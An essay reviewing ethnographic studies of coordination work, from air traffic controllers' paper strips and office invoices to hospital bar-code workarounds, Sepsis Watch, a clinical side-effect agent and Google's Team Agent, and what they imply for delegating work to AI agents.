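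French air traffic controllers who seemed to be off duty were monitoring too. In light and moderate traffic, team members without a position stood chatting near those who had one. During interviews, a controller would sometimes stop in mid-sentence to pick up a phone or deal with a problem at a nearby position, then finish the sentence up to half an hour later. A senior controller said they did this deliberately, to keep in practice. As a result, controllers who were getting busy rarely had to ask for help. Bystanders could not notice that an AI agent was in difficulty unless its designers made the difficulty noticeable, and a misleading display could lead them to believe that somebody was already dealing with the problem.

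Handling the strips also helped controllers remember flights and stay attentive. Taking a strip from the printer and putting it in a holder made the controller register the new flight. When controllers took over a position, most touched every strip and rearranged a few. They also checked each aircraft in turn, first on the radar and then on the strips, even when traffic was quiet. Several distrusted tools that would spare them this routine in busy periods, because they feared that in quiet periods they would get more bored and stop paying attention. This objection applies even to an AI agent that writes and sorts the strips perfectly, because the people who have to step in when something goes wrong may know less about the traffic.

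### Control rooms that tried to do without paper

Paris might have been unusual, so Mackay compared eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands, spending between several hours and two days at each of the other seven. The strips differed in colour, size and detail, but their basic layout was similar enough for any controller to read most of the information. Controllers arranged the strips differently depending on the traffic. In Paris they kept them in columns, so they could easily put two conflicting flights side by side. In Bordeaux, where civilian flights shared the airspace with the military, controllers laid them out on a stepped table roughly according to where the aircraft were. They described the board as "getting yellow" when it filled with yellow strips.

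Mackay visited Maastricht because the centre had reportedly got rid of paper, but only the sectors with the simplest traffic had done so. The host, who was not a controller, said that staff had switched to electronic strips. Over two days, the researchers saw only one person use them, a student taking a qualifying test. The others ignored them, explaining that the strips were arranged automatically, "making them useless". Every controller there kept a pad of paper made from the backs of old flight strips and took notes by hand.

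Something similar happened at the Amsterdam approach centre, where the host said that controllers "never write on strips anymore". He let the researchers take about 50 used strips, and 80% had handwriting on them. Both hosts may have been honest, but relying on interviews with them alone would have misled the researchers.

Maastricht is weak evidence against electronic strips in general, because controllers there had little need to plan. Aircraft stayed in a sector for two to five minutes, compared with an average of 25 minutes or more in Paris, so controllers could mostly react to the radar. They might have ignored any kind of strip. Mackay also had no measurements showing that paper made flying safer. She argues that the existing system was very safe, that strips supported many of the habits that seemed to make it so, and that designers were proposing to remove them without knowing what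 else would be lost. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a replacement must fail.

Paper strips also had faults, because they could be misplaced. A student who was too busy to deal with a strip stuffed it in his pocket, then spent several uncomfortable seconds trying to remember where it was. In one control tower, where staff threw strips from one position to the next, a strip fell on the floor and the receiving controller didn't notice immediately. Such incidents were apparently very rare, and the aircraft still appeared on the radar. Mackay proposed keeping the paper and connecting it to the computer, so that controllers could go on handling strips while the software picked up what they wrote.

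Many air traffic services have since adopted electronic strips, so paper cannot be essential. The Maastricht controllers objected only to a display that sorted itself. Electronic strips could preserve much of what Mackay observed in Paris if they stay where a controller puts them, on a screen that colleagues can also see. An AI agent that kept the board in order would bring the Maastricht problem back, even if it always chose the best order. Mackay concluded that rearranging the strips mattered more than the final layout, because it was how controllers kept track of the traffic.

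## What it takes to follow an office procedure

Paying an invoice looks much easier to delegate than directing aircraft. Nothing has to happen within seconds, the documents are in a file, and the office usually has a written procedure. In the 1970s, many computer scientists who wanted to automate offices saw clerical work as a series of prescribed steps. They had trouble programming even routine jobs because the procedures office workers described to them were too loose. Suchman studied this looseness in the summer of 1979, a few years before her photocopier study.

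### An invoice with a missing page

In *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), Suchman follows a single problem in the accounting office of a large corporation. She audiotaped the staff's conversations instead of relying on interviews.

As written, the procedure is simple. When one of the corporation's sites orders goods, copies of the purchase order go to the supplier, the receiving department and the accounting office. The receiving department ticks off the items as they arrive and sends accounting a copy of the list. When the supplier's invoice comes, a clerk matches the three documents, checks the prices, quantities and tax, and starts the payment. If the goods come in instalments, the clerk notes each payment in the margin of the purchase order.

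The trouble began with an overdue invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The purchase order was missing, along with any notes in its margin. The receiving department had ticked off all eight items, but the paid file contained invoices for only items 3 and 8. The corporation therefore seemed to owe money for six items, yet the supplier had told the clerk that paying for items 6 and 7 would complete the order.

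The clerk and her supervisor first assumed there was another payment somewhere. The supervisor searched the folder of past payments to the supplier, while the clerk went back over the documents they already had. The clerk remembered a woman at the supplier's office telling her that the overdue invoice was the third for this order. She already had three, counting the overdue one, so perhaps there was no other bill to find. Then she noticed that the invoice for item 8 was only a second page. The $117 tax on it was too much for item 8 alone, so the missing first page must have listed other items. Packing slips attached to the invoice showed which ones.

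| Items | What the file showed | What the staff worked out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Received and paid for | Paid on the first invoice |
| 8 | Received and paid for | Paid on page two of the second invoice |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Received, with no record of payment | Paid on the missing page one of the second invoice |
| 6 and 7 | Received, with no record of payment | Still owed, on the third invoice |

The supervisor told the clerk to phone the supplier and ask for page one, as a favour in return for settling the overdue bill. According to Suchman, once staff have established what is owed, they pay as though the file were complete and fill in the missing documents afterwards.

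Suchman argues that the procedure described how the file should end up, and the staff had to work out how to get it there. They produced the orderly file, although the designers of office software treated it as a record of someone following set steps. An auditor who found the documents in order might also suppose that the clerk had simply gone through the steps. Suchman denies that the staff were faking anything. The debt was real, and the file had to show a stranger why they had paid it.

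This is one episode, and Suchman calls the study suggestive. Better filing would have prevented this muddle. An AI agent with scans of the same papers might also have spotted the page number and the odd tax figure faster than the clerk did. It would have known about the third invoice only if somebody had written down what the woman said on the phone, and it would have needed permission to pay with a page missing. Finished files would be a poor guide to when such a payment is acceptable, because they make it look as if every document was in place beforehand.

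Suchman argued that designers could build either a system that accepts only the finished product, so that staff have to resolve every difficulty before they enter anything, or one that helps staff investigate. She also thought full automation of such work was "neither possible nor desirable", but one invoice is not enough evidence to establish that.

### A print shop that had to account for its work

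*Workflow From Within and Without* (Bowers, Button and Sharrock, 1995) describes the drawbacks of the first kind of system in a group of British print shops. A printing company with more than 2,000 staff had won a contract to run a government department's print shops. The contract required a system that tracked work on the shop floor, and the department inspected the system's reports at a monthly audit. The researchers did fieldwork at three sites, two in the north of England and one in London.

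Jobs arrived with little warning, and some were due the same day. Office staff put them in the operators' trays with the most urgent on top, but operators rarely worked straight down the pile. An operator would look for a long, simple run, set the machine going, and use the time to scan the next few jobs. A long run could also keep a machine busy over lunch, with one operator starting it and another finishing it. Staff often began regular monthly jobs before the order came in. They could hear from a change in a machine's pitch that a paper tray was nearly empty, and would refill it for a colleague who was elsewhere.

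At one northern site, a large window separated the shop floor from the customer counter, where a woman called Mary worked. Office staff gave her jobs that she could put down whenever a customer came in. When the shop floor was overloaded, an operator could look up at her, get a nod, and pass some work across.

The tracking system, which the researchers call PF2, had keypads around the shop floor. Operators had to enter their names and the job number when they started a process. When they finished, they had to enter these again, along with the materials they had used and wasted. PF2 accepted only jobs that already had a number. It allowed one operator per process and one process per operator at a time.

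These rules made much of the ordinary work impossible to record. A job that someone had started early did not exist in the system. An operator who had logged a long run could not log the scanning they did beside it, although scanning took more labour and the company wanted to bill for it. If three people shared a big job, they had to agree which of them would be logged as doing it and which two would appear idle. An operator who took over a colleague's machine at lunchtime had to log in as that colleague. The keypads were most burdensome for small jobs, because recording two copies took about as long as recording 20,000.

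Staff in London tried to use the system as its designers intended, using some of its special functions. One let them log a batch of small jobs together, but it divided the materials equally among the jobs, so a customer who had ordered only white paper might appear to have used 0.09 sheets of blue. Another let them enter extra work after finishing it, if they had noted the time themselves. Staff worked overtime every week after the contract began. In six months they cleared their in-trays during the working day only once, after PF2 had been down for three days.

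Staff at the northern sites had a more drastic workaround. They registered jobs in the morning, then stopped using the keypads and wrote the details on the paper docket that travelled with each job. At the end of the day or the start of the next, one administrator typed everything in. The department got its reports and the printers worked as before, but nobody could use PF2 to see what was happening on the shop floor at that moment.

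A client has good reasons to want an account of what it is paying for, and Bowers and colleagues accept that PF2 might have been reasonable if the company had included the extra work in the price of its bid. Their evidence comes from less than a year of use, so staff may later have found better arrangements. Still, the study is a warning for anyone who asks an AI agent to learn how a company's work is done from its workflow records. From PF2's records, an agent would conclude that operators do one thing at a time and never start without an order, and it might then recommend running the shop that way.

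### Diagnosing faults by talking

PF2 at least left the printers free to talk, but a system could also remove conversation from a job. Suppose two telephone workers, one at each end of a faulty circuit, usually call each other and work out the problem together. Their company brings in a ticketing system that divides each repair into separate tasks and sends each task to whoever is available. A worker does one task, records the result on the ticket and moves on to another. The system would look efficient to anyone who counted talking as time away from work, but it would be a loss if the workers had been using those calls to diagnose faults.

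Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, found that the company's photocopier technicians relied on talk to diagnose difficult faults. He studied them from the mid-1980s and described their work in his book *Talking about Machines*. Before following technicians on their calls, he took the company's three-week course on one of the copiers. The technicians usually worked alone, but they ate together whenever they could and told each other what they called war stories about difficult repairs.

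Brand retells one of them in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*. Xerox had fitted a copier with an improved circuit board that no longer burned out when a certain electrical part short-circuited. Instead, the machine crashed and displayed an error code for a tripped circuit breaker. The manual listed components to replace for that code, but the part at fault was not among them. Two technicians worked on the problem for four hours. Eventually the machine ran long enough to display a second code, which appeared only occasionally and led them to the dead part. Anyone who heard the story would know to keep running the machine until the second code appeared.

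The manual was a decision tree, a series of tests in which each result determined the next step. It was meant to lead technicians to a repair without their needing to understand the fault. They preferred to work out what each test was for, partly because they had to explain the problem to the customer. But they valued the circuit diagrams, which helped them trace causes. They also used evidence that no manual mentioned. One technician started with the wastepaper bin, because customers had already sorted the bad copies from the good ones, and found a different fault from the one the customer had reported.

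About half of the problems with the copiers came from how people used them. Orr concluded that technicians maintained a relationship between themselves, their customers and the machines (Geiger, 2008, *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr*). They taught customers to describe faults properly, and worried more about a colleague upsetting a customer than damaging a copier.

Little of this reached the company's records. Orr and Crowfoot (1992) write in *Design by Anecdote* that Xerox measured technicians' work by the calls they took and closed, the time they spent and the parts they used. Officially, a technician needed only to be able to read and use hand tools. When the company planned to give technicians in the Denver district two-way radios, the planners expected them to share advice. The technicians first thought of using the radios as telephones, so they could stop borrowing customers'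 phones. Once somebody suggested talking to one another more, they saw its value. A survey asking what they needed might therefore have missed these conversations.

An AI agent could be very useful for passing on known solutions. The story about the misleading error code is easy to write down, and an agent could find it in seconds for a technician who had never met the person who told it. But somebody has to solve the problem first, and Orr found that new kinds of failure kept appearing. Technicians often solved hard cases by going over known facts with a colleague until one of them saw the facts differently. An agent might be able to take the colleague's place in that conversation if someone told it about the noises, the customer's habits and the contents of the bin.

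### Labelling messages as requests and promises

If so much depends on talk, software might help by making the talk more explicit. *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) describes The Coordinator, a message program based on this idea. Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, developed the approach with Fernando Flores. They drew on speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a way of doing things, such as asking, promising or refusing. Senders had to choose a message's type from a short list, write the content, and enter how it related in time to earlier or expected messages. The program could then track who had promised what and warn people when a commitment was at risk.

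Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, charged that the scheme carried "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions". Part of her argument drew on studies of recorded conversation, which show that what speakers mean develops as their listeners respond. "Could you look at this before Thursday?" might turn out to be a request or a way of finding out how busy a colleague is, depending on the answer. A sender who has to label the message must decide what it means too early, before the colleague has answered.

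Her larger objection was about power. The labels created a record that people could later use to hold each other to account, and the designers had decided for everyone that office communication was careless and needed fixing. She pointed out that the designers themselves had said the program worked best where users felt confident about their position and power. She also cited reports from workplaces where people used the parts they liked and ignored the rest.

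Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with the story of his grandfather's small business. His grandfather at first paid for things out of his pocket and put customers' money back into it, but as the business grew, he and the tax authorities needed proper accounts. Winograd argued that shared categories do for commitments what bookkeeping does for money. People who meet every day can clear up a vague promise in person, but an organisation with 10,000 employees around the world cannot rely on that. He agreed that no system of categories captures everything people mean, and he thought workers should help design the categories they use.

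Winograd also acknowledged that the software had failed in some settings. It had done much better at managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than at organising researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. His rule of thumb was that explicit structure helps where work already uses forms, but feels like an imposition where people have been coordinating informally.

In her rejoinder, *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) explained that she objected to some people deciding which categories were good for others, not to categories as such. She doubted that an organisation could have one neutral measure of effective coordination, since its members want different things. She also acknowledged that she had based her critique on the designers' writings and had not studied people using the program. Winograd relied mostly on his experience with his own products, so neither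 offered systematic evidence about the program's use.

The other cases in this section partly support both Winograd and Suchman. The accounts clerk could reconstruct the order only because the supplier numbered its pages and everyone used the same kinds of document, much as Winograd would expect. The printers had to describe their work in categories that suited a client's audit, and they worked overtime as a result, which was Suchman's concern. A telephone company in Spinuzzi's *Network* illustrates both points. When it was tiny, its staff probably passed on most of what they knew in conversation. As it grew, they needed written notes on customers, and a manager eventually threatened to fire anyone who did not write them as prescribed.

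Language models remove one practical objection to The Coordinator, because an agent can sort messages into requests and promises without asking anyone to label them. This makes Suchman's question about power more pressing. If someone writes "I'll try to get to it by Friday" and an agent records a promise, the sender may not find out until a reminder arrives or a manager asks why the work is late.

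### Unstated work in these offices

These cases point to four kinds of judgement that the written procedures left out:

- Judging which record is current. At the northern print sites, the dockets were up to date during the day and the database was not, which would mislead an agent that treats every file as current.
- Knowing when a rule may bend. The accounts staff could pay without page one because they had established that the debt was real. The printers started jobs without a number when they knew that the order was coming.
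- Knowing whom to ask. The accounts supervisor sent the clerk back to the supplier for the missing page, and copier technicians turned to colleagues who might have seen the fault before.
- Judging how firm a commitment is. Users of The Coordinator had to choose a label even when they and their colleagues had not yet settled what they were agreeing to.

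## How hospital staff keep care aligned and fit AI into it

Hospital staff often have to rearrange well-planned care because a patient can get worse, refuse treatment or fall asleep, whereas an invoice stays the same while a clerk works out what to do with it. Strauss contrasts hospital work with factory work, in which a limited range of uniform products goes through predictable tasks towards clear goals. Patients have widely varying problems, the results of treatment are hard to predict, and patients do some of the work themselves.

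Strauss's ideas about articulation work drew partly on an intensive observational study of acute care hospitals, which he mentions in *Creating Sociological Awareness* and reported with three colleagues in *Social Organization of Medical Work* (1985). The book centers on the "illness trajectory", meaning the course of a disease and all the work people do to manage it. Staff have to keep the patient safe, run machines, relieve discomfort and look after the patient's feelings, and any of these jobs can interfere with the others.

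### One patient's recovery from surgery

In his 1988 article, Strauss explains how nurses prevent chest infections after routine surgery. He describes a typical patient and doesn't count how often each problem occurs.

After surgery, the patient needs to take deep breaths at regular intervals and cough up phlegm, sometimes with the help of a simple breathing device. Patients can do much of this alone, but it hurts, so nurses explain before the operation why the exercises matter and how to do them. Afterwards the patient may be too heavily medicated to take this in. Nurses also judge the risk of infection from the patient's age, heart and circulation, and type of surgery to decide how often and how vigorously the patient should do the exercises. They time the exercises to avoid peak pain and watch for signs that the routine needs to change.

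This can go wrong for ordinary reasons. A busy nurse forgets to give the explanation, or an emergency leaves no time for it, and the patient later refuses to cough. The doctor misjudges the pain and prescribes a drug that doesn't control it. The drug makes the patient sick, which can upset the balance of fluids and gives the staff something else to monitor.

If nobody can persuade a high-risk patient to do the exercises, the staff may turn to a machine and medication to loosen the phlegm. The machine requires a respiratory therapist, whose work has to fit around everyone else's. Another patient may delay the nurse who should give pain relief before the therapist arrives. If an infection develops anyway, the doctor has to change the treatment, and the patient may stop trusting the staff.

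Suppose an AI agent booked the therapist's visits. It could read on the drug chart when the next dose of pain relief was due, but somebody would have to tell it that the nurse was still with another patient. The nurse would be best placed to do that, but was already behind.

Strauss observes that when routine treatment goes to plan, coordination can seem automatic even to the staff. It becomes visible when a case turns into what he and his colleagues called a "cumulative mess", in which one treatment causes side effects, the drugs for those side effects cause more, additional specialists get involved, and people get angry.

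### Gaps between shifts, wards and patients

The late dose of pain relief is what Cook, Render and Woods (2000), in *Gaps in the continuity of care and progress on patient safety*, call a gap. They define gaps as discontinuities in care, which may be losses of information, losses of momentum or interruptions. Gaps appear when shifts change or when a patient moves from a hospital to a rehabilitation centre. They can also appear within one person's work, as when a nurse looks after several patients.

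Cook and colleagues argue that staff anticipate, notice and bridge most gaps as part of their normal work, so neither they nor outsiders see it as a separate activity. Staff deal with similar gaps on days when nothing goes wrong, but this is easy to overlook, so accident investigators, who usually find many gaps when they look back, may wrongly conclude that the people involved were the weak point. Cook and colleagues conclude that hospitals become safer by understanding and strengthening staff's ability to bridge gaps, which contradicts the common view that safety means isolating the system from unreliable humans.

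Their argument is a useful corrective, but a hospital can't use it to determine which of its staff's improvised solutions are safe. They also warn that researchers know little about how people find and bridge the new gaps that appear when a system changes. For instance, an AI agent could close one gap by sending a full medication history ahead of a transfer, but open another if staff on the receiving ward stopped phoning to ask about the patient. Hospitals had already been through this kind of change with bar codes.

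### Scanning the drug and the patient

Giving a drug is the last step in the medication process, so colleagues have little chance to catch a mistake the nurse makes there. Bar-code systems add a check at this point. The nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband before giving the drug and recording it. If the drug or the patient doesn't match the doctor's order, the system raises an alert, and the nurse either corrects the mistake or overrides the alert and gives a reason.

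Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff at five American hospitals used these systems between 2003 and 2006. They combined five methods:

- They observed and shadowed nurses giving medication at two of the hospitals.
- They interviewed nurses, pharmacists and managers.
- They sat in on staff meetings about the systems.
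- They took part in one hospital's step-by-step review of how the process could fail.
- They analysed a month of override logs from four hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses.

They found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff skipped a step, such as scanning the wristband. In one, nurses recorded a drug as given before they had seen the patient take it. In the other seven, staff changed a step or added one that the rules did not allow. For example, staff stuck copies of patients' bar codes on carts, doorjambs and supply cupboards, and some nurses wore several copies on their sleeves.

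Koppel and colleagues traced these workarounds to 31 probable causes, and most workarounds had several. Batteries died and wireless connections dropped. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some bar codes wouldn't scan because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan. The pharmacy might send two 20-milligram tablets when the scanner would accept only one 40-milligram tablet. Some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms, so a nurse at the bedside could not see a warning on the screen in the corridor.

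Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medications they charted and 4.2% of the patients. They had to enter a reason each time, but in about three-quarters of the medication overrides, they wrote only that the bar code would not scan. These entries don't show whether the label, the scanner or something else was at fault.

The override logs also missed workarounds that produced a valid scan. When a nurse scanned a copy on a doorjamb, the computer recorded a correct identification, so these records could mislead an AI agent just as PF2's could.

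### How one workaround can help and harm

Koppel and colleagues found no malice behind any of the workarounds. Many solved a real problem, but also removed a check or left a false record:

| What staff did | What it made easier | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned a copy of the patient's bar code instead of the wristband | Giving a drug on time without waking the patient or replacing a damaged wristband | The scan matches the copy, but the drug goes to somebody else |
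| Recorded a drug as given while still preparing it | Answering the computer's prompt straight away | The patient refuses the drug or vomits, and the record still shows a full dose |
| Scanned one packet several times for a dose made up of several packets | Finishing a slow job faster | One of the other packets holds a different strength or a different drug |
| Muted the alarm | Letting patients sleep | The nurse doesn't hear a warning about the wrong drug or patient |

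A nurse who knows the patient and scans a copied bar code will usually give the drug to the right person. The check is meant to catch the rare case when the nurse is mistaken, and the workaround removes it even though the scanner still beeps to signal a match. Years without incident may therefore be weak evidence that the habit is safe.

The check also did some good. In one year at four of the hospitals, staff apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 alerts about a mismatched drug or patient, or nearly four for every 1,000 times they gave a drug or identified a patient. Koppel and colleagues did not measure errors or injuries, so their study does not show which workarounds are most dangerous. They note that breaking the rules may sometimes help patients, as when a nurse gives an urgent drug without stopping to scan it.

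Studies of skilled work can make every departure from procedure look wise, because the researchers have worked to understand the reasons for it. The bar-code study helps correct that impression. It recommends watching what people do, finding out why, and fixing the cause, because following the policy should nearly always be easier than working around it. The hospitals reduced several of the workarounds by changing their systems and policies, but the wider problem has lasted. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), a consultancy newsletter, reports that an observational study by Mulac and colleagues still found widespread problems with bar-code medication systems.

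Workarounds also affect anyone who later relies on the record. In one example, the pharmacy supplies a 10-milligram syringe of morphine for a patient who needs 4 milligrams. The nurse gives 4 but charts all 10, because recording a partial dose takes extra steps. If a doctor asked an AI agent how well the patient's pain relief was working, the agent might base its answer on two and a half times the real dose. A capable agent could notice that the order was for 4 milligrams and ask which figure was right. It would have no such clue if a patient spat out a tablet after the nurse had recorded it.

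### Relaying the warnings from Sepsis Watch

Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat if they catch it early, but it can be difficult to diagnose. A team at Duke University and its health system developed Sepsis Watch, which uses deep learning to estimate how likely each patient in the emergency department is to develop sepsis. The system only produces a risk score and leaves the next step to people, so it is not an AI agent, but it is one of the best-described early attempts to fit AI into hospital work.

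Most of what researchers know about this work comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and her colleague Elizabeth Anne Watkins. Elish (2018) based an early account on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation in the emergency department and cardiac intensive care unit, while collaborating with the team that built the tool. This is much less observation than Mackay's four months with air traffic controllers. *Repairing Innovation*, the later report by Elish and Watkins, drew on a two-year study, according to PS News (2023).

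The hospital had its rapid response nurses relay the scores to doctors. This meant telling doctors about risks to their own patients, which upset the usual relations of authority between the two professions. Elish and Watkins report that the nurses managed this hierarchy and did "emotional labor", handling their own and other people's feelings as part of the job. For example, a nurse with a high score to report might wait until the doctor was free and word the warning so that it didn't sound like an accusation of having missed something. The nurse would also need the doctor to take the next call. *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society conversation between Elish and two Duke staff members, mentions the nurses' knowledge of the team's schedules as one of the things that made the system work.

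Elish and Watkins call this repair work, because the new tool had broken existing expectations about who tells whom what. They found it was often hidden and undervalued. A hospital that bought the same software but had no nurses with the time and standing to make these calls would get only part of what Duke used.

A more transparent model might not have made the nurses' job much easier. Drawing on the same project, Sendak, Elish and colleagues (2020) argue in *The human body is a black box* that explaining how a model works has limits as a way to ensure accuracy and accountability in practice. An AI agent could now message the doctor directly, and might use the rota to choose a good moment. The doctor would receive the warning sooner, but without a colleague on the line to answer questions about the patient or argue the case.

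Elish and Watkins also claim more broadly that technology-driven innovation "will always require corresponding repair work", in a passage that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes. A study of one tool at one health system can't show that this is always true, but the printers' trouble with PF2 and the nurses' trouble with bar codes make it more plausible.

Fitting a warning system into a hospital doesn't guarantee that patients will benefit. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, reports that many AI early-warning systems have failed to reduce deaths and some may lengthen stays in intensive care. Only a handful of rigorous trials exist. Most studies compare a hospital before and after it introduced a system, so anything else that changed in the meantime could explain the result. The nurses' work at Duke helps explain how a tool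 came into use, but it doesn't show how many lives the tool saved.

Researchers and professional bodies still describe adoption as the harder problem. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, a 2026 case study, describes fitting a system into local practice as arguably a greater challenge than the system's technical faults. A report by the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society calls reliable integration into real care the main constraint on clinical AI. It also notes that much use of AI by clinicians and patients already happens outside any formal governance, where no implementation team is likely to see the workarounds.

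### An agent that reads cancer patients' notes

Hospitals have since begun to install AI agents. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has deployed a general-purpose agent platform inside its own closed network. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on the platform's speed, its answers to questions about hospital documents and five demonstrations. The deployment shows that a hospital can run a large model and its harness on its own premises. However, the paper is a technical evaluation, and ward staff would raise different questions.

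A narrower agent at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, offers better evidence about the people involved. It looks for side effects of immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that can make the immune system attack healthy organs. These reactions may appear weeks or months after treatment, and the signs are scattered through notes that clinicians write in their own words. Every morning, the agent screens the notes of patients who have had one of these drugs in the past year. It proposes a severity grade, attaches the supporting evidence, and sends the case to a person for approval.

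Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues (2025) based *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* on their own experience of the project and interviews with 21 people who had worked on it. The interviewees included engineers, managers, clinicians and the research coordinators who used the agent's output. Gallifant and colleagues estimate that less than 20% of the effort went into prompts and model development, and over 80% into putting the agent to use.

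The 80% is an insiders' estimate for one project. It covers five "heavy lifts": connecting the data, validating the model, showing that the system was worth its cost, watching for changes in its behaviour, and governance. Validation alone included about six months of preparing patient notes with agreed correct answers, which many engineers would count as part of developing a model. The estimate therefore doesn't show that four-fifths of the work was articulation work or reorganisation, but it does support the view that a hospital which budgets only for building the agent will run out of money early.

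Some of the work was the kind that ethnographers describe. The team had planned to analyse notes in real time, which would have required expensive custom engineering, but then they looked more closely at what the result was for. The agent's first intended use was to identify patients for a biobank, a store of samples for research, and staff had 96 hours to register each patient. A daily check was enough, so the team could use a database that the hospital already refreshed every 24 to 36 hours.

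The notes also needed interpretation. The people who prepared the correct answers had to decide whether a note recorded a clinician's finding or only what the patient had reported, and whether a diagnosis was confirmed or only possible. Two people labelled each note, and a cancer specialist settled their disagreements. Without these checks, the team could not have told the agent's mistakes from inconsistent labelling. The agent also made some clear mistakes, such as blaming immunotherapy for a problem when the note did not mention immunotherapy.

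Responsibilities were easier to write down. Before work began, the team drew up a chart of who would carry out each decision, who would answer for it, and whom to consult or inform. Gallifant and colleagues credit the chart with eliminating email chains that could have stalled the project. This fits Winograd's rule of thumb that explicit structure helps where work is already formal, as hospital decisions about data and hosting tend to be.

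Much of the work continues after the agent goes live. Model providers released updates about once a month, so validation became a permanent job, and changes in vendors' tools forced the team to rebuild parts of the system every few months. Kellogg told MIT Sloan that sectors such as retail might need less of this work, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to delegating ordinary office work.

### What the agent did for staff

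An agent for the same task has shown a benefit in a controlled test, which could help justify all this effort. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, published in October 2026, reports a trial in which clinical trial staff annotated side effects with and without the agent's help, in random order. Annotation took 2.71 minutes less with the agent. The odds of getting every detail right were 45% higher, though the statistical uncertainty ranged from almost no improvement to roughly double the odds.

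Staff also agreed with one another much more often. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.51 without the agent and between 0.82 and 0.85 with it. But two people who see the same suggestion may agree because both accepted it, even when it is wrong. Accuracy also improved, so deference probably isn't the whole explanation, but the gain in accuracy was much less certain than the gain in agreement.

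The agent did less well on new notes than on past ones. On past notes, it scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects, on a measure that combines how many real cases it found with how many of its findings were right. It then ran on new notes for three months, without affecting care, and scored between 0.72 and 0.79. The two scores were averaged differently, so they aren't exactly comparable, but a hospital that had tested only on past notes would probably have expected too much. The agent was also weaker at grading severity than at detecting side effects, scoring 0.66 on past notes.

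Running the agent costs about two cents per note, which is little compared with the staff time it saves. But the trial timed only the annotation, not the labelling, monitoring and repeated validation that Gallifant and colleagues describe. They also caution that saving 10% of a clinician's time on a task doesn't cut costs by 10% or let the hospital treat 10% more patients. The clinician may spend the time on other necessary work.

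The task also suited an agent unusually well because the evidence was already in writing, nobody needed an answer within minutes, and a person checked each result before anyone acted on it. The nurse who has to get a patient coughing before the pain relief wears off has none of these advantages. To delegate part of that job, a hospital would have to start with the parts that leave a reliable record, and the bar-code study suggests that somebody should first watch how staff produce that record.

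## What happened when an AI agent joined working teams

Team Agent, an experimental agent that Google staff built and studied, had a much broader job and far more freedom than the cancer agent in Boston. It worked in the group chats of more than 20 teams, where it could file bug reports, create documents, schedule meetings and message people without being asked. Qadri and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of those teams in June and July 2026. The teams had their own habits before the agent joined, so its mistakes reveal much about the unstated coordination the teams relied on.

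### What Team Agent could read, remember and do

Team Agent had its own account, so a team could give it access to a folder or code repository as it would for a new colleague. An administrator in each team chose which folders, documents and types of bug the agent could access by default, and individual members could share more. People could call on the agent by tagging it, but it also followed conversations and acted without being asked. Its developers had instructed it to be friendly and sociable, and it could react to messages with emojis.

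Each team had its own copy with a separate memory. The developers also set rules about consent and privacy:

- Every member signed a consent form before the agent joined the team.
- The agent could start private conversations only with people who had agreed to them and were on a list the team controlled.
- Anything a person told it in private stayed out of its context in the group chat.
- Adding "#NoAgent" to a message, document or bug stopped the agent from reading it.
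- A team could remove the agent from a chat or withdraw its access at any time.

Over five months, the deployment produced more than 41,000 conversational turns, including over 11,000 responses from the agent. These figures measure use, but the findings come from the 17 interviews, in which the researchers asked each person to recall a time when the agent had helped and a time when it had done harm. Four of the 17 had used it for only a week. The researchers did not use the logs to count how often each kind of trouble arose.

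The agent's main developers are among the paper's authors. Researchers who joined after the deployment designed the study and analysed the interviews, and the developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotations. That is a sensible safeguard, and the results don't flatter the agent. But everyone worked for one technology company, where staff are used to trying out new AI. The developers had also made Team Agent highly proactive to see how people would react, so a less proactive agent might have caused less trouble.

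### Old files, new versions and a vice-president

Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current and authoritative. It cited outdated or speculative notes in discussions "like it's the law of the land", as one participant put it. Checking the dates would not fully solve this, because a two-year-old design may still be in force while yesterday's is only a suggestion. Team members know which documents still apply because they were there when the documents were written or have heard about them since.

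In a related mistake, the agent flagged differences between versions of a document as contradictions, even though people had changed the document on purpose. In one team, it left a string of comments saying that passages were wrong or needed updating. The next day, developers stopped work to read a pile of notifications and found that nothing was wrong. A colleague with the same doubt might have asked one person about it.

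The agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody ever opened, according to one participant. People can suggest an idea in a chat and drop it without giving anyone else work, but once the idea has its own document, colleagues have to decide whether to read, correct or ignore it.

In another team, the agent tagged the vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs. Qadri and colleagues explain that the agent confused having a place in the organisation with taking part in the daily work. This is probably one of the easier mistakes to prevent. A team can write down who deals with bugs, and a more capable model might infer this from who dealt with earlier ones.

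### An unfinished poster

One participant had saved a half-finished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, the participant said it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the poster.

The agent broke no access rule, because the poster was in a shared folder. But colleagues don't usually look through each other's drafts, and the participant was relying on that. A better model might have avoided this particular mistake, because someone who is eager to show you something presumably hasn't shown it to you yet.

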